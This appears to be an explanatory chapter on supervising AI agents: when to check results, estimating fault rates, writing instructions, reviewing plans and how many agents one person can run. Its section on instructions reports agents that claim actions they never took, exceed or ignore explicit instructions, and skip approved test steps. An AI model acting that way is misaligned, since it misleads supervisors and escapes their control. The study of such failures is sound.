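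The effort needed to check a result also depends on what the agent leaves behind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Although 83% came with their code, only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Checking can take far less time than doing the work. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that decides whether a maze has a way out. If the AI draws the path, a person can confirm the answer in seconds without solving the maze. This check can't prove that there is no way out, because the maze may have another path even if the one drawn runs through a wall. Checking the contracts list has a similar limit. If the agent quotes the relevant clause beside each renewal date, the manager can quickly confirm the dates on the list, but not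 whether the agent left out a contract.

### Several results at once

If each result has a 5% chance of a fault and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault is 40% in ten results (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% in twenty. Giving every result the check that finds 60% of faults would reduce these chances to 18% and 33%.

Checking every result can take more time than it saves, even when the batch is likely to contain a fault. If a fault in any of the ten would waste 400 minutes, ten quick checks would take 150 minutes and save 120 on average. Running many tasks also leaves the manager less time to spare. When she can't make every check that would save more time than it takes, she should start with those that save the most per minute of checking, ranking them by q × d × L / c. She should also use a higher L for results that feed into one another. If a fault in any of four results would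 spoil the papers for a board meeting, those papers have a 19% chance of being spoiled.

Independence is a strong assumption for agents that run on the same model, read the same files and take instructions from the same person. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a shared price list is out of date, which would spoil all ten results, and each result also has about a 2.1% chance of a fault of its own. Each result still has a 5% chance of being faulty, and the average number of faulty results per batch is still one half. But compared with independent faults, the chance of at least one faulty result in the batch falls from 40% to 21%, and the chance that all ten are wrong rises from about one in ten trillion to 3%.

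When the results depend on a shared price list, finding one bad forecast raises the chance of a fault in each of the other nine results from 5% to 61%, whereas with independent faults that chance would not change. She should therefore find the cause and look for it in every result. Checking the price list itself may be better still, since one check can then prevent faults in all ten results.

Shared causes of error also make a second agent a weaker safeguard. Two independent agents that are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong once in 400 tasks, but two that share the price list are both wrong about once in 33. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) also notes that correlated failures limit how much redundancy can reduce risk.

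### Estimating the chance of a fault

The manager can estimate q by keeping a record of thorough checks, noting for each the kind of task, the model, the method of checking and any faults she found. Suppose she has thoroughly checked 30 forecasts and found no faults. The fault rate could still be near 10%, because at a rate of 9.5% she would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no faults in 30 forecasts.

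Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. After n checks without a fault, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming to have had no deaths or complications with new keyhole techniques. The manager would need 60 clean checks to bring the limit down to 5%, and 300 to bring it down to 1%.

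Using the upper limit as q to be cautious can backfire, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the rate of false alarms. Using that limit makes a false alarm seem more likely, and so puts the chance that she had the disorder at only about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead estimated the false-alarm rate from what was known about the test and the advice of medical experts, which puts the chance at about 5%.

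Overstating q can also hurt the manager. She might go back to making forecasts by hand, though she makes more mistakes than the agent does, or spend time on forecasts when another task needed it more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Ten results at 10% each would seem to have a 65% chance of containing at least one fault.

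Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with what one already believed. A simple way is to express the belief as two numbers, a and b, as though one had already seen a faults and b sound results. The estimate of q is then a / (a + b). After n further checks that find r faults, a becomes a + r and b becomes b + n − r. (The two numbers define what statisticians call a beta distribution.)

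Suppose the manager starts out expecting one forecast in ten to be wrong, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten forecasts, so a = 1 and b = 9. If she checks thirty forecasts and finds no faults, b rises to 39 and q falls from 10% to 1/40, or 2.5%. If two of the thirty had contained a fault, a would be 3 and b would be 37, and q would be 7.5%.

Before she began, the 15-minute check that finds 60% of faults was worth doing if a faulty forecast would waste more than 250 minutes. After thirty clean checks, that threshold is 1,000 minutes. It would be 333 if she had found the two faults. A forecast that could waste 600 minutes was therefore worth checking at first, but no longer is after the clean record. Under the beta-binomial distribution, which predicts results for a batch from the same numbers, the chance that her next ten forecasts are all sound is 39/49, or about 80%.

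Her starting belief has a large effect when she has found no faults. If she had given the same 10% only as much weight as one checked forecast, thirty clean checks would have lowered it to 0.3%. She can't avoid the problem by assuming she knows nothing, because Winkler and colleagues show that the usual ways of representing ignorance disagree when no faults have been found. After thirty clean checks, three of them give 3.1%, 1.6% and zero. She does better to write down what she expects and why. Doing the calculation on paper also helps because, in the experiment with three tasks, people revised their beliefs only about half as far as the evidence justified.

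### What belongs in the record

Only a checked result can count as a success. If the agent produced 100 forecasts and the manager checked 30, counting all 100 as sound would lower q to 0.9% and raise the threshold from 1,000 minutes to 2,750. Faults found by accident need a separate list, because adding them without also counting the sound results around them would make q too high. The checked results should also be a random sample, since forecasts that looked suspicious will have more faults than the rest.

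A check that misses many faults makes the estimate of q too low. If a check finds faults in 3 out of 100 forecasts and catches 60% of faults, the true fault rate is about 5%. If it catches only 15%, the true rate is about 20%. Thirty clean results are compatible with a fault rate of up to 16% for the first check and up to 63% for the second.

The share of results in which a check finds a fault is already an estimate of q × d, so the manager can decide whether to keep making the same check without knowing the catch rate. She multiplies that 3% by L and compares the result with c. A common mistake would be to treat the 3% as q and multiply it by 60% again, which gives a threshold of 833 minutes instead of 500. To know how many faults are getting through, she does need the catch rate, which she can estimate by having a second reviewer check some of the same results.

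Some checks hardly distinguish good work from bad. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, who reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Even many approvals from such a check are very weak evidence that the work is sound.

### Separate records, and when they go out of date

Suppose faults occur in 2% of contract lists and 20% of forecasts, and a fault in either wastes 200 minutes. The usual 15-minute check prevents an average loss of 2.4 minutes per list and 24 per forecast, so the manager should check only the forecasts. If she records equal numbers of both together, she will estimate q at 11% and expect any check to prevent a loss of about 13 minutes, so she will check neither. If a fault wasted 300 minutes, the combined record would lead her to check both.

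In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity if she keeps a single record for both tasks. Separate records would fix that, but her trust might still have poor resolution. If she estimated the fault rates at 10% and 12%, her average would be exactly right, but she would still treat two very different tasks almost alike.

Splitting the record by kind of task leaves less evidence about each kind. Thirty clean checks spread evenly over six kinds leave five for each, and five clean checks are compatible with a fault rate of 45%. It makes sense to separate tasks that can go wrong in different ways, such as finding dates and choosing prices, and to keep together those that differ only in subject.

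Trust in an agent should depend on the time as well as the task, because after a change of model the old record comes from an agent that no longer does the work. In an example from Chu and Huang, a partner is either good at a type of job and succeeds 90% of the time, or weak at it and succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that it is good starts at 70% and rises to 87.5% after one success. A software update then has a 40% chance of replacing the partner's ability with a new one that is equally likely to be good or weak, so the chance that the partner is good falls to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%.

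The next job therefore has a 26.5% chance of failing. Failure costs 12 units, so delegating the job costs 3.18 units on average, slightly less than the 3.5 charged for a guaranteed backup. Without the update, delegating would have cost 2.1 on average. If the first job had failed, the chance that the partner was good would have dropped to 25%, and the update would then have raised it to 35%. An update makes an agent's past record less informative, whether good or bad, so a supervisor who gave up on an agent a year ago has reason to try it again.

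The example also includes a different type of job, but success at it makes no difference because the partner's abilities at the two types are independent. Real abilities are rarely independent, but a good record on one kind of task is still only weak evidence about another.

A rougher way to handle a new model is to give old checks less weight. If the manager halves the weight of her thirty clean checks, her counts become 1 and 24, which puts q at 4% and the threshold at 625 minutes. How much to reduce the weight is a matter of judgement. For a new kind of task, she may have to start again from her initial belief. Early checks are then worth more than the rule suggests, because it counts only the faults they find and leaves out how what she learns will improve her later decisions.

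### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers usually have them answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) calculates two scores from this procedure. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Both scores leave out cases where the advice matched the first answer, because researchers can't tell whose judgment the person relied on in those cases.

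In an experiment testing the scores, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time.

People gave up their first answer 29.6% of the time when the AI was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures together suggest otherwise, because someone who ignored the advice and changed their answer at random three times in ten would have scored about the same. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%. That suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, though the rise from 29.6% to 38.9% was at the edge of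 statistical significance.

Two scores are useful because they can move in opposite directions, which a single score could hide. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people who classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice.

These measures fit delegated work poorly. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 20 had participants decide before they saw the advice. The product manager has no first answer to compare with the agent's, because she delegated the forecast to avoid making it herself. A study of people like her could record the share of faulty results they use and the share of sound results they reject or redo.

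Even these shares would depend on how each decision turned out. Fok and Weld object to this using an example in which an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice then counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer to judge the person's strategy, which is sound if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. The checking rule is also based on what the supervisor could know at the time, but it includes the stakes and the effort of checking. By that standard, the manager can be right to check thirty forecasts even if none of them turns out to contain an error.

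A good reliance score doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who are 80% and 50% accurate on their own and use the same AI, which is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right and follow it only then. Their reliance is equally good, but the first person ends up 82% accurate and the second 55%.

### Whether language models calibrate their own reliance

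Agents face the same decision when they hand parts of a task to other agents. In October 2026, Chu and Huang published a test of seven language models in 324 scenarios, including the one with the software update. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test or buy a backup. The scenarios stated all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

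Most of the models bought too many tests. In 74 scenarios they could pay to test one of two partners before starting work, and in 32 of these no test was worth its price. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046. Of the 108 needless tests bought across all the models, 61 would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have changed what the model should do next. Models skipped worthwhile tests less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so the most, in 8 of the 42 scenarios where a test was worthwhile.

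The models were worse at learning from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best choice was to start with a slightly more expensive way of working because it revealed how good a partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so once. Yet in seven scenarios where an explicit audit was the best way to learn about a partner, Sonnet chose the audit every time. How often a model checks is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges how much to rely on a partner.

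Chu and Huang also reran 24 of the scenarios, giving the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable, so they only had to choose an action. They compared decisions that followed the same earlier steps in both runs. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong that it had previously got right. Even with q worked out for them, these models often failed to weigh it properly against the costs.

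## Choosing tasks and agreeing a plan before the agent starts

The product manager can change most of the numbers in the checking rule before a session begins. Choosing a task whose result is quick to check lowers c. Giving the agent a copy of the customer database instead of the real one lowers L, and telling it that prices went up in January lowers q. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues analysed, putting more effort into planning was one of the main ways developers coped with the demands of supervision.

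### Which tasks are fit to leave unwatched

A task is suitable to leave unwatched when checking the result takes much less work than producing it, the supervisor can undo what the agent does, and a mistake can do only limited damage. It should also be clear what counts as finished, and the agent should need little information that only the supervisor has. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind include all of these criteria in their list of task characteristics. They call the first three verifiability, reversibility and criticality, which are already part of the checking rule. The other two are subjectivity, how far success is a matter of preference, and contextuality, how much background the task requires and how sensitive that background is.

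Suppose the manager needs a new supplier of shipping boxes and has four quotations. Calculating each supplier's yearly charge is a good task to delegate, because she can check a total against the quotation in a minute or two and nothing happens until she acts on it. Judging which supplier would be most pleasant to deal with is largely a matter of preference, and depends on phone calls that aren't recorded in any file. Placing the order is easy to check but hard to undo.

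"Find us a new box supplier" contains all of these. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, which means delegating a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise splitting it until each part matches an available check. The manager would then delegate the cost table and place the order herself. The proposal is supported by argument rather than experiment, and after a task is split, every part can pass its check without the parts fitting together. For example, four totals can each be correct but not comparable if only one of them includes delivery.

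### What engineers hand over

Engineers who use agents every day have arrived at similar criteria. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They delegated work that was self-contained, that was easy to verify or whose quality was not critical, and one praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They kept design decisions for themselves, along with anything that required knowledge of the organisation or "taste". One engineer knew a great deal about how the team's code worked that Claude did not, and called this the "cold start problem". Doing the job was often quicker than writing all of that knowledge down.

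The engineers' criteria don't include reversibility, perhaps because programmers routinely save earlier versions of their code and can go back to them. Someone who delegates emails or payments doesn't have that protection. The engineers also delegated tasks that bored them. On average, 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they would not have enjoyed. But whether a task is boring doesn't indicate how well an agent will do it, and someone who delegates a task out of boredom may neglect to check the result for the same reason.

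They disagreed about whether to delegate unfamiliar work. Some gave Claude tasks in areas they knew little about if the tasks seemed simple, while others stayed with familiar work so that they could verify the output. The second group has the better argument when mistakes would be serious, because judging whether a task is simple takes some knowledge of the area. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

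More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, although they used Claude in about 60% of it. The 20% figure is imprecise, because some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others a light check. It also dates from when the best models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share of Claude Code use that went to design and planning had risen from 1% to 10% in only six months, so the percentages are likely to go out of date sooner than the engineers' reasons.

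Some tasks are simply too small. One engineer would not bother with Claude for anything that took less than ten minutes. Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding the agent would take more effort than the task. (Another reason, which 51% gave, was wanting to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.) Tomašev and colleagues call this limit a complexity floor. Roughly, delegating saves time when

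m > i + c + q(1 − d)L

where m is the time the manager would need to do the job by hand, i is the time she needs to write the instruction, and the last term is the average loss from faults that her check misses. Suppose the box comparison would take her 180 minutes by hand, the instruction takes 20 and the check 25. If 20% of such comparisons contain a fault, her check finds 80% of faults and a missed one wastes 1,000 minutes, the right-hand side is 20 + 25 + 40 = 85, so she saves 95 minutes. With a ten-minute job, five minutes of writing and five of checking would leave nothing to save. The formula leaves out the time she spends on repairs, which counts against delegating, and the mistakes she would have made herself, which count in favour.

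### Writing the instruction

A weak instruction for this task would be "Compare the box suppliers and tell me which is best." The agent would have to guess what "best" means and might well choose the lowest price per box. If that price applies only to orders of 5,000 and the firm's storeroom holds 3,000, the recommendation is wrong, but the agent couldn't tell from the quotations because they don't mention the storeroom's capacity. A stronger instruction has six parts.

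| Part | Strong version |
|---|---|
| Goal | "Recommend one of the four suppliers in the Quotes folder for 20,000 boxes a year. I will use this to sign a one-year contract on Friday." |
| Context | "Our storeroom holds 3,000 boxes, so no single delivery can be larger. A late delivery stops our shipping, so delivery time matters more than a saving of 2% or 3%." |
| Limits | "Use only the quotations and the suppliers' public websites. Work in a copy of the folder. Don't contact anyone." |
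| Tests of success | "Give the yearly cost for each supplier, with delivery and without tax. Beside every price, quote the line it comes from. If a quotation leaves out a charge, write 'not stated'." |
| When to stop | "Stop and ask me if a quotation has expired or gives no price for orders of 3,000 or fewer. Stop after 45 minutes in any case and show me what you have." |
| What to report | "One page with the recommendation, the cost table, every assumption you made and anything you could not check." |

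Stating the goal and the context addresses the most common reason for stepping in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. The storeroom is easy to leave out because the manager has known about it for years. Tomašev and colleagues use an aviation term, the authority gradient, for a gap in experience or standing that hinders communication. A more experienced person may wrongly assume that the other knows something and make too vague a request, which an agent may not challenge.

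Evidence for the other parts comes from complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and found 6,623. In the largest category, with 15.4% of cases, the agent kept running without making progress, which is the reason for the 45-minute limit. Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of cases and stopped before finishing it in 4.5%, so limits and tests of success are both useful. In another 10.3%, agents reported actions they had never taken, which is easier to notice when each price has a quoted line beside it. These percentages are shares of complaints, and when the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the ranking bore no relation to the one from Reddit. The figures therefore show that each failure happens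 but are weak evidence of how often.

As with the renewal dates in the contracts list, the manager can use the quoted lines to confirm the charges listed, but not to find any that are missing. The instruction to write "not stated" is meant to make missing charges visible.

A stopping rule works best when it names something the agent can observe. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but an agent that misses the ambiguity will not pause. If the rule is to stop when a quotation has expired, the agent has a reason to check the date. When several agents are running, the limits should also keep each one away from the others' files.

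Agents may ignore even a clear instruction. Of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues found, 13.0% were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction. Many software projects store standing instructions in a file that agents read before each task, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares such files from 268 projects with 6,541 code changes that agents made there. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they almost never followed. For important limits, the manager should therefore make the unwanted action impossible where she can. For example, an agent that has only a copy of a folder cannot damage the original, even if it ignores its instructions.

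### Approving a plan as a check before the work

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the relevant files and proposes what it will do, and the supervisor edits or approves the proposal before anything changes. Reviewing the plan takes time, as any check does, but a fault found at this point is easy to correct because there is no finished work to redo. The supervisor can find only faults that are visible in the plan, and may miss even those.

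He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people judge an agent's plans. Their 248 participants worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting an alarm. An assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each step into one action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the actions as the assistant carried them out, do both, or do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was good and three for which it was flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top rating of 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating.

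Between 75% and 97% of participants had calibrated trust on the tasks with good plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% did on the tasks with flawed plans. The gap arose because participants trusted nearly all the plans, good or flawed. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone saw the same plans, and on average 87% of participants trusted the good ones and 87% trusted the flawed ones. Their approval therefore didn't indicate whether a plan was good, and it caught only about 13% of flawed plans while rejecting the same share of good ones.

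One of the flawed plans was for a currency order in which the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the assistant took only one action per step, so it left one of them out. The assistant never completed the order correctly with that plan, yet at least 80% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. According to He and colleagues, people misplaced their trust in such plans because the plans seemed plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of the task. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

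Letting people edit the plans did little good. It raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.4, and its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited the good plans, and the average ratings of those plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the assistant carried out the alarm task without further help, it succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time when people had been able to edit the plan.

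The measure of calibrated trust is rather strict. The plan for the credit card bill counted as flawed, but the assistant still got the right result with it in 78% of cases when it ran alone, so trusting that plan was fairly reasonable. The participants were also crowd workers with only a few pence at stake on each result. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and newer models presumably write fewer flawed plans. People won't necessarily spot more of the remaining flaws, though, because a model that writes better also makes a wrong plan more convincing.

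Professionals don't always read plans closely, even for their own work. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That can be reasonable under the checking rule, but one of them said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour later. People reject plans far more often than single actions, but they can't reject a plan because of a fact they don't know. In another case, careful reading would not have been enough because the plan overlooked a network restriction mentioned only in another team's internal wiki.

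Felder and colleagues responded by building Waypoint, a tool that makes the weak points of a plan easier to find. The agent must list the sources it read and those it could not reach, the evidence for each assumption, the alternatives it rejected and the tests that will show each phase is complete. The developer can comment on any item, reject an assumption or add a test. In an experiment, 16 developers planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

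Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The developers used the extra time to make more requests about the plan's substance. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times in the 16 sessions with Waypoint, compared with 6 times in the 16 sessions without it. Requests about what the software should do rose from 7 to 15, while requests about the plan's presentation fell from 12 to 7.

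They also rated themselves more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about a codebase the developers had never seen before, so it could easily have missed a real gain in understanding. Even so, a supervisor should be wary if she becomes more willing to approve a plan without understanding it any better.

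### Why an approved plan may not be followed

Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help, and traced 51 requirements that the developers had added during review. Agents met 31 of the 33 requirements in Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 in ordinary ones. Six of the seven they missed in ordinary plans concerned tests, a final check or delivering the work in small steps. One developer had asked for a comparison of the finished work with every requirement in the original request. The approved plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it. Such omissions can also mislead a supervisor, who may do less testing herself after reading that the agent will test its work.

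Waypoint's better record can't be credited to the review alone, because Waypoint also told agents to log evidence for each test while they worked, and the two sets of requirements differed in size and kind.

An approved plan has no special hold over an agent. It is text in the model's input, and the model chooses each action on the basis of everything it has in front of it, which after an hour includes many files, error messages and earlier attempts. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied the effect in 21,120 runs in which four models fixed bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change. They scored how well each run complied with its plan as

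(coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of planned stages that took place, order is the share that took place in the right sequence, and focus falls below 1 if the agent adds other kinds of work. An agent that finds the code and changes it, but skips the reproduction and the test, scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

Some models followed the plan much more closely than others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and the two DeepSeek models often left out stages or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which fits the explanation that the plan gets lost among newer text. All four models are now small or old, so the exact rates no longer mean much. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Agents without a plan fixed some bugs that agents with a plan did not, because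 the agents with a plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to pass that test.

An agent can also fail while following a good plan. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants ended up with a top-rated plan 717 times, and the result was wrong in 235 of those cases. Nearly all these failures came from a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount, or from a step the assistant could not turn into a valid action.

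Approving the plan therefore can't replace checking the result. Felder and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who barely reviewed finished code, having already seen it in the plan. The plan is more useful as a checklist for reviewing the result. If the manager approved a plan to include delivery in all four totals, she should check each total for a delivery charge.

### When a short trial is better

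Heavy planning takes effort that is easy to overlook when the plan turns out well. In the Waypoint experiment, agents passed all of the researchers' tests with each of the 32 plans and in 16 further runs without a plan. For small features with clear requirements, planning made no difference to the test results. However, the tests were narrow, and one program passed even though it lacked the web and mobile changes in its plan.

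The Waypoint plans led agents to meet 20 more of the developers' own requirements, but added about 157 minutes of review across the 16 sessions, or roughly eight minutes per additional requirement. That time is well spent on a rule about who may see deleted files, but not on the wording of a label. Several developers similarly preferred a careful plan for large or risky changes and a quick one, or none, for small changes.

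A detailed plan also fixes decisions when the supervisor knows least about the job. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fixed plan is not enough for a long or uncertain task, because prices, data and priorities may change along the way. Liu and colleagues found that leaving a necessary stage out of the plan did more harm overall than giving the agent no plan, and that adding sensible extra stages could also lower success. A supervisor who doesn't know how a job is done may get better results by stating the goal and the tests of success than by dictating the steps.

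One participant in the experiment by He and colleagues would have preferred to "plan, test, observe", and then return to planning. The product manager could ask the agent to work out the yearly cost from one quotation before it starts on the others. That takes a few minutes, and if the total leaves out delivery, she can correct the instruction before the agent repeats the mistake with the other three. A trial shows how the agent interprets her instruction, and it can expose wrong dates and amounts that a plan would not reveal.

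A trial suits work that the manager can throw away, or work that she can judge when she sees it but can't describe beforehand, such as the tone of a help page. A plan is better when the first action is hard to undo, or when an early choice, such as how to organise a customer database, determines everything after it. A trial also has to stay small enough to review. One practitioner who had let agents work without a plan ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review". An agent may handle a simple quotation well but a complicated one badly, so the manager should try it on the most awkward of the four, perhaps the one with volume discounts and a separate price list for delivery.

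## How many agents one person can supervise

While an agent works on the most awkward quotation, the product manager can start something else. The number of agents she can keep going depends on their neglect time, which is how long an agent works usefully without attention, and their interaction time, which is how long it then needs her. Robotics researchers combine the two in an estimate called fan-out:

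agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention, one person can supervise five agents, attending to the other four while the first works.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out for people directing several robots at once. Fan-out is one divided by the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and that share is interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. In the example the share is 5/25, or a fifth, so fan-out is five. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treated the result as an upper limit and showed how to estimate it from experiments with a single robot. The manager could do something similar by timing a few ordinary sessions before running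 several at once.

The estimate depends heavily on what she counts as attention. If the 5 minutes cover only writing the instruction and answering questions, and checking the result takes another 10, interaction time is 15 minutes. She can then supervise about two agents (20/15 + 1 ≈ 2.3) instead of five. She can still start five, but at 15 minutes each she can't finish more than four sessions an hour. If the five take regular turns, each will spend 40 minutes of every 75 waiting for her, and she will finish no more work than she would with three.

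A person who runs as many agents as the formula allows has hardly any time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, the manager can run three agents if each needs 5 minutes, which would keep her busy 60% of the time, but only one if each needs 15 minutes, because two would keep her busy 86% of the time. The 70% figure comes from people controlling vehicles, so it is only a rough guide for office work.

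Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. It reports that the number of robots people handle falls further below the limit as the gap between the two grows. If the manager checks each agent every 5 minutes when it could have worked for 20, the estimate drops from five agents to two. If she leaves each one for 40 minutes, it sits idle for 20 minutes out of every 45.

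A longer neglect time can also require more attention than it saves. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic, which take great effort to write. Very detailed instructions to an agent have the same drawback.

### Agents that wait unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time that machines spend waiting for a person:

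agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. On the busier mission, accounting for waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

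One of the displays highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the comparison is weak, but the result is a reason to be careful with tools that give a supervisor more to look at.

The corrected formula counts each minute a machine waits as a minute of the person's time. That is reasonable for a drone that may be flying into danger. But an agent that has stopped to ask about a monthly contract usually does no harm while it waits, so the manager can run more agents than the corrected formula allows, as long as she accepts some idle time and doesn't skip any checks.

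### When needs are irregular or linked

If five agents each need 5 minutes of the manager's time in every 25, she can serve them all without delay only if they need her one after another. If the averages stay the same but the times vary at random, following the exponential distribution that queueing theory commonly assumes, each request waits about 6 minutes on average and the agents get a fifth less work done. The manager still has nothing to do for a fifth of the time, because sometimes several agents need her at once and sometimes none do. Real sessions are irregular too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

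Averages also hide differences between tasks. Crandall and colleagues proposed checking, for robots of different kinds, whether each one can work alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Here is that test applied to the four agents the manager started at nine, with invented times in minutes.

| Agent | Works alone for | Then needs | The other three need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password fix | 10 | 3 | 26 |
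| Sales forecast | 40 | 15 | 14 |
| Contracts list | 30 | 5 | 24 |
| Help page | 25 | 6 | 23 |

These agents work alone for about 26 minutes on average and need about 7 minutes of her attention, so by the basic formula she can supervise four. But the password agent fails the test because it may need her again after 10 minutes, while the other three take up 26 minutes of her time. She would do better to finish the password fix first and then start the other three together, since they pass the test without it.

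The formula also assumes that the agents are independent. Crandall and colleagues define this to mean that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. The agents aren't independent if one is writing the manager's help page on resetting a password while another is changing how resets work, because each change to the program may require another correction to the page.

Even with a single agent, neglect time is hard to measure, because an agent can look busy after its work has stopped being useful. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that builds a forecast on last year's prices may work for 40 minutes before it stops, but its useful neglect time ended when it opened the wrong price list.

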